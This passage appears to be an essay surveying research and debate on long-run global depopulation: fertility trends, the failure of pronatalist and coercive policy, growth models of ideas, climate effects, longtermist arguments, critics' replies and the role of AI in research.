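The result shows only that inheritance is not enough by itself, and small changes reverse it. If 85 percent of daughters kept the habit, the product would be 1.02 and the group would grow. A group averaging six children, or about three daughters, would grow even if it lost nearly two-thirds of them. Long-run growth therefore depends on whether any group will maintain its birth rate and keep enough of its children.

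The evidence so far suggests that most will not. Arenberg and colleagues found falling fertility in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, and in all 16 groups of Indian women they defined by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. In the United States, completed fertility was about 20 percent lower among women born in the 1970s than among those born in the 1940s, for both religious and non-religious women.

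Geruso and Spears also cite a simulation in which a small group with very high fertility needs about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. That would be too late to prevent a long decline, but the group would still overturn the four-fifths figure if it kept growing, because it could eventually add any number of births.

In 2024, Spears and his coauthors described lasting low fertility as plausible enough to study, but by 2026 they were calling it "a likely future". *Childless or Child-fewer?* (Geruso and Spears, 2025) compares recent generations of women in advanced economies with those born 20 years earlier. The later generations had 0.25 fewer children per woman on average. Rising childlessness explained only 38 percent of that decline, and the rest came from mothers having smaller families. In 12 of 31 countries, even mothers averaged fewer than 2.1 children, so helping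 more people become parents would not bring fertility there to replacement level unless parents also had more children.

### Policy and coercion

No government has brought fertility back from a very low level to replacement and kept it there. Geruso and Spears explain that a subsidy can raise the yearly fertility rate by persuading people to have children sooner, without changing how many they eventually have. Generous family support hasn't prevented low fertility either. The Nordic countries spend about twice as large a share of national income on family benefits as the United States, but in 2019 Sweden and the United States both had a fertility rate of 1.70, and Finland's was 1.35.

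Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, cite estimates that a payment at birth worth 10 percent of a household's yearly income raises births by about 4 percent at most. Raising the fertility rate from 1.66 children per woman to replacement takes an increase of about 23 percent.

Force has not lastingly raised fertility. Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost impossible to get, which briefly raised the yearly fertility rate but did not change completed fertility, according to *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), an economics blog post about the 2026 article. This fits the Lawson and Spears model, in which an abortion ban can even lead women to have fewer children over their lives.

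Geruso and Spears go too far, though, when they write in *With a Whimper* that coercive policies in both directions did terrible harm "without changing aggregate fertility rates". Elsewhere in the chapter, they accept that coercion contributed to China's fertility decline. The same blog post describes a study by Kimberly Babiarz and colleagues of China's "Later, Longer, Fewer" campaign, which preceded the one-child policy. The campaign lowered fertility by almost one child per woman, about 31 percent of the decline before 1980, mostly because women had fewer children over their lifetimes. It also led to about 180,000 additional missing girls, through neglect or possible infanticide. Coercion can therefore reduce births, while doing terrible harm, but there is no comparable case of it permanently raising them.

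### An older population with fewer new ideas

An ageing population is the most familiar downside of depopulation. If the world's fertility rate settled at 1.2 children per woman and people still stopped working at 65, there would be about 150 older people for every 100 of working age, three times Japan's ratio in 2019.

Marois and Lutz (2026), in *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy*, agree with the Texas group that birth rates may stay low but reject its pessimism about the consequences. They argue that better education, higher employment and rising productivity can make up for a smaller workforce. Spears and colleagues accept that these changes would soften the effect but doubt that there will be good substitutes for some kinds of personal care.

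The group's larger worry is that a smaller population may produce fewer ideas. Ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person can use a theorem or a vaccine design without leaving less for anyone else, so everyone can benefit from the additional ideas a larger population can produce. In 2022 the economist Charles Jones showed that in standard models of this process, economic growth can stop if the population keeps shrinking.

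Let A be the stock of ideas, which determines productivity, and N the number of researchers. The stock grows at the rate

(dA/dt) ÷ A = αN ÷ A^β.

Here α measures how productive researchers are, and a positive β means that new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Multiplying both sides by βA^β gives

d(A^β)/dt = αβN.

Each researcher therefore adds the same amount to A^β every year. If the number of researchers shrinks at a steady rate η, then N = N₀e^(−ηt), and all the work that researchers will ever do adds up to N₀ ÷ η researcher-years. A^β then approaches a finite limit:

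A^β → A₀^β + αβN₀ ÷ η.

Suppose productivity is growing by 1 percent a year when the number of researchers starts to fall by 1 percent a year, and β is 3.1, the value that Budolfson and colleagues use. Productivity would never rise more than about 58 percent above its starting level. If the number of researchers stayed constant instead, productivity would reach that level in 100 years and keep rising, but it would take about 1,000 years to triple. In this model, growth slows even with a stable population, but it doesn't stop.

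Better education could raise α, and a larger share of people could become researchers. Either would delay the limit, but the share cannot exceed 100 percent, while the population can keep shrinking. The equation also assumes that only humans do research, so research done by AI would change the result.

The equation leaves out natural resources, which are divided among more people as the population grows. Eden and Kuruc (2023) put both effects into one model and found that, with realistic values, a larger population leads to higher income per person in the long run. In a later version, they conclude more cautiously that "marginal" increases in population would "likely" raise incomes. This doesn't show that a much larger population would be better still.

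Other economists find that resources matter more. Henderson, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Change, Population Growth, and Population Pressure*, estimate that projected population growth will reduce incomes by more than even an extreme climate scenario would, with the worst damage from both in similar places. Kuruc (2026), however, argues that a smaller population would bring negligible direct environmental benefits, and that sustainability depends on policy, ingenuity and public money. Both could be right if crowding hurts particular regions while new ideas help everyone, but their findings support different policies. David Weil, one of Henderson's co-authors, has also argued that replacement fertility is "neither natural nor optimal nor likely". He shares the group's doubts about a recovery but doesn't accept that replacement is the right goal.

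### The climate benefit

Budolfson and colleagues tested the common expectation that a smaller population would help with climate change. They compared two futures in a version of DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. In one, fertility follows the UN path and then settles at 1.66 births per woman. In the other, fertility rises immediately to replacement level in every country below it, and the population eventually stabilises at about 13.5 billion. No government could bring this about, so the comparison exaggerates how much higher birth rates would worsen climate change.

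By 2200 the larger population has about six billion more people, a difference of 90 percent, but the world is only 0.08 °C warmer, at 4.25 °C above pre-industrial levels instead of 4.17 °C. The warming is similar because population momentum keeps the difference between the two populations below 10 percent until about 2080, and emissions per person are much lower by the time the gap is large.

A simpler calculation in the paper shows the same effect. If emissions per person fall at rate d and the population grows at rate g, future emissions total E₀ ÷ (d − g), where E₀ is current annual emissions. With d at 1.8 percent and the population shrinking by 0.2 percent a year, that total is 50 years' worth of current emissions, or about 56 if the population immediately stops shrinking. People have already emitted about 50 years' worth, so the sum of past and future emissions rises from about 100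 to 106 years' worth.

The result depends on emissions per person continuing to fall. In the paper's worst case, where they fall much more slowly, the larger population adds 0.47 °C by 2200. Even then, income per person is eventually higher with the larger population, as it is in all 192 of the paper's versions of the model. In the main version, productivity is about 3 percent higher by 2100 and more than 10 percent higher by 2200. If people can one day remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale, a larger economy could remove more of it, leaving the planet cooler than it would be with the smaller population.

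However, more births lower income per person for several decades, because children need support before they can work. The model leaves out biodiversity, other kinds of pollution and the possibility that parents and governments invest more in each child when there are fewer. The paper lists the Musk Foundation among its funders, which is direct evidence that Musk's money supported some of the group's research as well as the centre.

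The slow pace of population change also weakens the case for urgency. According to *How do declining fertility and climate change interact?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, readers can also take *Is Less Really More?* to mean that low birth rates will do little harm for a long time. A 3 percent difference in productivity by 2100 is small. The better reason to act early is that a long delay makes the eventual population permanently smaller.

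### The speed of history

Kuruc, who worked on most of these estimates, has also raised a serious objection to how people interpret them. In *Population, Ideas and the Speed of History*, a working paper on the Population Wellbeing Initiative's site, he argues that faster population growth brings both people and ideas into the world sooner, so the same events happen earlier and each person's life may be no better.

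This follows from the equation for ideas, in which A^β depends on the total amount of research done so far, not on how quickly people did it. Suppose that the next 20 billion people are born over 150 years in one world and over 300 years in another. If the same share of them do research, the last of them will have about the same stock of ideas in both worlds. When incomes are compared in 2200, the larger population looks better off partly because more people have already lived by then.

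On this view, a larger population improves lives on average only if more people live in total. Lasting depopulation reduces that total, so it isn't harmless under Kuruc's argument. But people born during the decline would be no poorer than those at the same place in the order of births in a stable world. The loss would be the later, richer lives that never happen, so the case against depopulation depends heavily on whether those lives count for their own sake. The answer also changes if humanity ends on a fixed date, because with a larger population more people would live before then.

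The objection doesn't apply to some costs, because they depend on how many people are alive at the same time. A new drug costs about as much to develop for a million patients as for a thousand, and a small population can support fewer specialists. Geruso and Spears discuss both effects in *With a Whimper* but don't estimate the size of either.

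## The case put to longtermists and the public, and the replies

An older population and slower growth would affect people over the next two centuries. Longtermists care more about the thousands of years after that, and most concentrate on preventing a sudden catastrophe. Since 2023, Spears and his colleagues have tried to persuade them that humanity could also lose its long future gradually, by becoming too small to protect itself or keep making progress.

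### From a symposium to a book chapter

The group made this case at the Global Priorities Institute's workshop on 19 June 2023, in a symposium called "The Spike", their name for the graph of births over human history. Vyas presented the projections, and Geruso argued that birth rates would not recover on their own. Spears suggested public investment on a scale that cannot be judged from past experience, and a social movement focused on what people value. Kuruc disagreed with part of the usual case, arguing that people misunderstand how population size affects innovation. He argued that the more likely harms come from losing the advantages of having many people alive at once and from his "speed of history" effect.

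Geruso and Spears kept innovation among their main arguments in *With a Whimper*, their working paper of the same year. The paper starts from a diagram in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, in which each stick figure stands for ten billion future people. If ten billion people were alive at all times over the next 500 million years, MacAskill would need five million figures to represent all 50 quadrillion people. If the whole world had the US fertility rate, three figures would be enough.

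MacAskill's figures show how many people could live if nothing prevents it, while the three figures show how many would live if low birth rates never ended. Geruso and Spears don't expect the decline to continue until only one couple is left. Their argument only requires the decline to last a few centuries, until the population is so small that a disaster could wipe it out, even though a larger population would survive the same disaster.

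The paper concentrates on what a small population could still do and leaves aside the value of the missing lives. A world with far fewer people would have fewer molecular biologists, for example, and might not produce anything like the mRNA vaccines against COVID. It would also have fewer people to keep existing knowledge in use, a problem that Jones's growth model leaves out, though better computers might make up for the shortage. Kuruc (2023), in *Population Flows and the Speed of History*, mentions MacAskill's related worry that economic stagnation could prolong a period of high extinction risk for humanity.

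Geruso and Spears also suspect that a society unwilling to invest in the billions who might live in the next hundred years will not invest in people thousands of years from now. They call this a "squishy conjecture" and offer no proof.

The paper was due to appear as a book chapter in 2023, but the book, *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad for Oxford University Press, came out in 2025. By then the chapter's title had been shortened to "Depopulation and Longtermism". By Geruso's account, the published version uses shortened arguments from *After the Spike* about the living standards of the average person. It also describes a less extreme decline than the draft. The draft described a fall to "a few million or few hundred million" people, while the published version mentions only a fall to a few hundred million, after which the population might stabilise or keep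 shrinking. The published version includes a large and lasting setback as a danger, as well as extinction.

### The cost of deflecting an asteroid

The difference between a few million people and a few hundred million matters a great deal for the draft's main example. Suppose that an asteroid will kill everyone unless people pay to deflect it. The cost, F, is the same however many people there are. If N people have an average income of y, they need a tax rate of

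F ÷ (N × y).

In a world of ten billion people, a 0.1 percent income tax raises as much as everyone in a world of ten million earns, and twice what a 50 percent tax would raise there. Geruso and Spears assume that incomes per person are equal in the two worlds. This favours the smaller world, which they expect to be poorer.

The contrast is so sharp because they chose a population of ten million. A world of 500 million could raise as much with a 1 percent tax as ten million people could with the 50 percent tax. In the later part of their main projection, births halve about every hundred years, and at that pace the population would not fall to ten million until after 3100.

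A few hundred million people could therefore afford the rocket, but they might lack the specialists and industries to build it. The paper doesn't estimate how many people that would take. It uses ten million births a year as a rough marker of trouble, a figure the authors call arbitrary, and notes that births were last that low around 800 BC. That comparison makes the future sound emptier than it would be, because people in 800 BC died young. The projection assumes a life expectancy of 100, so ten million births a year would mean a population of at least a billion, about as many people as were alive in 1800.

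The authors concede a more important limit in a footnote, where they set aside threats whose likelihood depends on population size. The example works for asteroids and supervolcanoes, which occur regardless of what people do. But many longtermists worry more about engineered pandemics and AI, and a larger population might invent dangerous technologies sooner.

Kuruc and Fryxell have studied this possibility. In their simplest example, once 200 billion people have lived, humanity invents a technology that destroys it. Extra births today then bring the invention forward without changing how many people ever live. Permanent depopulation would still be a loss, because if births stopped at about 146 billion, as in the main projection, nobody would invent the technology, but 54 billion fewer people would live. In the fuller model, extra people in the near future can be harmful, neutral or beneficial,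 depending on the risks humanity faces.

### After the Spike

*After the Spike* came out on 8 July 2025 and made the case to a general audience. Its co-author Geruso had been a senior economist in the Biden White House (Mounk 2025), and the book is partly an attempt to interest the political left in falling birth rates. Life & Letters (2025), a UT Austin magazine, pointed out that the book proposes no policies.

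The book first answers the case for a smaller population. On Hear This Idea, Spears gave the example of air pollution in China, where the population grew by about 50 million in the decade after 2013 while particle pollution fell by more than half. The government closed coal plants and made factories adopt cleaner technology. He concludes that environmental damage depends much more on what people do than on how many people there are.

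The book then argues that progress comes from people, that people benefit from others who want the same things, and that a world with more good lives is better. Each claim has its own chapter in the contents list that Spears posted in *Announcing our book, After the Spike, and an Opportunity to Help* (2025). The second claim extends the asteroid argument to everyday life. A bus route needs enough passengers, and no baker will make a whole pie for one person who wants a slice. The chapter for longtermists had left out the third claim.

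The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025), in *Debate*, urged all his readers to order the book and called below-replacement fertility perhaps the simplest and most probable extinction risk. The authors don't go that far, because they think it's silly to extrapolate the decline forever.

Population Connection's *Population collapse?* (2025) argued that it would be "a very positive development" if people chose smaller families and the population slowly shrank to two billion over 375 years. Spears replied on the podcast that a stable population of any size needs an average of about two children per woman. Even someone who wants two billion people therefore needs birth rates to rise eventually, or the population will keep shrinking below that.

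### Whether the problem can wait

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum debated the draft chapter in 2023 and the book in 2025. A common objection in 2023 was that the draft extends a recent trend much too far, because low fertility and cheap contraception are both new and a shrinking society would differ from today's in ways nobody can foresee. Kuruc replied that a recovery would also be new, since Israel is the only rich country with enough births to replace its population. The world has never had a long decline caused by low birth rates either, so he argued that either outcome would break with the past. He expected a substantial period of depopulation. One of his critics agreed but thought it would end after a modest fall.

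A common reply in 2025 was that depopulation is less urgent than AI, factory farming and poverty, because the population won't start falling for decades and later generations could deal with it. One reader wanted the wider public to give depopulation more attention but didn't want effective altruists to move money or staff away from those other causes. Others objected that a larger population would eat more factory-farmed animals and include more people in extreme suffering.

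In his critical review *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb* (2025), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf makes the strongest case for waiting. The book he reviews cites a statistical forecast of a 90 percent chance that global fertility will stay below replacement until 2300, but Karpf doubts that anyone can forecast social behaviour even a century ahead. He imagines that in 2175 about four billion people might have far more buildings than they need, and suggests that they might respond by having slightly larger families.

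Spears's evidence gives some reason to doubt that response. He told Hear This Idea that young women who win a lottery don't go on to have more children than those who play and lose, so extra resources may not raise birth rates much. But a lottery win changes one household, while Karpf imagines a change in the whole society, and nobody has observed anything like it.

Karpf also rejects the comparison with climate change. Each year of emissions makes global warming harder to deal with, he argues, but having few children now doesn't prevent later generations from having more. Geruso and Spears had an answer in the draft chapter, citing the idea of a "low fertility trap". Once jobs, customs and expectations have adapted to small families, having a large one may become harder.

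This is plausible but hard to test. To measure whether people have more children when their friends do, researchers need something that changes the friends' family size without directly affecting anyone else. Spears and some collaborators spent so long looking for such an event that they named themselves the Tornado Club, after one of them suggested using a tornado. A tornado wouldn't work, because it would affect everyone nearby.

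Even Chappell doubts part of the argument for urgency. *After the Spike* says that a later recovery leaves the population permanently smaller, but that is true only if fertility never rises above replacement. Chappell's *Review (#2/2) of After the Spike* points out that fertility need not stop rising at that level. If it reached 2.3 children per woman, each generation would be about 12 percent larger than the last, and two generations would make up for one generation of decline at 1.66. The people who would have lived in the meantime would still be missing, and Chappell thinks this is reason enough to start early.

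For longtermists, the case for acting now depends mostly on whether low fertility reinforces itself. If it does, research into its causes is worth starting early, even though population decline is decades away. Geruso and Spears ask for little more than this research, and they compare the present to the 1960s, when scientists knew that carbon dioxide would warm the planet but could not have designed today's energy policies.

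### The fear of coercion

When Geruso and Spears shared the ideas in the draft with a colleague in public health, she told them, "But you know what is going to happen." She meant that politicians who favour inequality and coercion would use depopulation to justify repressive policies. Geruso and Spears wrote that her concern deserved attention and respect.

Karpf thinks the book makes this outcome more likely. The book never uses the word "pronatalism", the usual name for campaigns to raise birth rates. Its main text doesn't mention Musk, although the authors thank his foundation in the acknowledgements. It spends a chapter and a half on Paul Ehrlich, who warned of overpopulation in 1968. Karpf argues that with pronatalists such as Vice President JD Vance in power, a liberal case for more births will help people whose aims the authors would find abhorrent. *Why Should We Worry About Declining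 Birth Rates?* (2025), a critical review in the socialist magazine Jacobin, discusses the book alongside right-wing pronatalist conferences and says the book presents low fertility as a threat to civilisation.

Spears answered this kind of criticism on Hear This Idea. He argued that if people on the left refuse to discuss birth rates, they leave the subject to those on the right, some of whom wanted to reverse women's equality long before they worried about fertility. He also gave Texas as an example of coercion failing. The state repeatedly restricted reproductive health care, yet its fertility rate in 2023 was 1.8, lower than in any year before COVID. According to Chappell's review, the book also explains that such restrictions can discourage couples at high risk of miscarriage from trying for another child.

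The Texas figure is weak evidence by itself because it doesn't show what the rate would have been without the restrictions. Better evidence would not fully answer Karpf either, since a politician who wants to ban abortion for other reasons can cite depopulation whether or not a ban raises births. Spears rejects that use of the work, but the authors cannot prevent it.

Karpf favours universal preschool, generous parental leave and cheaper housing because they would help families now. The authors also want parenting to be easier, so the disagreement is mainly about whether warnings of depopulation help to bring about such policies. Karpf thinks the warnings help the other side more. Neither he nor the authors have evidence about the book's political effects.

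### What AI changes

In the 2023 draft, Geruso and Spears acknowledged that AI might one day do much of the work that now needs people. But they asked whether anyone could be confident that this would happen within 300 years, and warned that depopulation could reduce the number of scientists and engineers too far before then.

That now looks very unlikely. The main projections have world population peaking between the 2060s and the 2080s, and AI is already producing original research. Even if AI takes another 30 years to match the best human scientists, it will do so before the population peaks.

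By 2025 Spears had a better answer than the race argument. The BCG Henderson Institute's *After the Spike with Dean Spears and Michael Geruso* says the two explain "why advances in AI and robotics will not replace humans". Spears was more cautious on Hear This Idea, where he said that AI might replace human researchers or make them more productive, as spreadsheets did, and that he didn't know which would happen. If people and AI work best in teams, each additional person becomes more valuable.

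Even so, progress may not need more people. Suppose that the amount of research, R, depends on the number of human researchers, N, and the amount of AI, M:

R = N^a × M^(1−a).

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the importance of human work. More AI makes each person more productive, as Spears suggests. If N shrinks at a rate η and M grows at a rate g, research still increases whenever

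(1 − a) × g > a × η.

Even if *a* were 0.9 and the number of researchers fell by 1 percent a year, AI would only have to grow by more than 9 percent a year. The book's claim, quoted by Reason, that "a larger future is a future with more total innovators" would then matter much less. It would keep its full force only if some essential part of research needed people and no amount of AI could make up for a shortage of them.

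Spears also argued that AI won't replace people as customers. If nobody else wants sandwiches, a sandwich shop won't open, however good AI is at running one. This is true, but AI could reduce the number of customers a business needs. A company with a fixed cost of $100 million that earns $100 per customer towards it needs a million customers. If AI cuts the fixed cost to $10 million, the company needs 100,000. The argument holds up better for things that depend on people being together, such as a lively city.

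AI might also raise birth rates by making children easier to look after. Spears accepts this is possible but points out that washing machines and infant formula made parenting easier while birth rates kept falling. AI could even offer new pleasures that compete with having children. Chappell is more hopeful. He thinks people may keep an advantage over AI in care work, at least until there are very realistic robots, and might spend less time at computers and more with children.

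None of this affects the argument that Spears considers most important, that good lives are worth having for their own sake. AI can do research without anyone to enjoy the results. Spears allows that the answer could change if AI systems can enjoy things in a morally relevant way, and one reader on the forum suggested that digital minds could one day far outnumber people. For a total utilitarian, though, happy digital minds would add to the value of the world without making the missing human lives any less of a loss.

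AI therefore most weakens the case that Geruso and Spears wrote for longtermists, which relied on what a large population can do and set aside the value of the lives themselves. Longtermists can still count the missing lives as a loss. But if birth rates would recover after a few centuries anyway, that loss is tiny compared with MacAskill's 50 quadrillion possible lives, and preventing extinction would matter far more.
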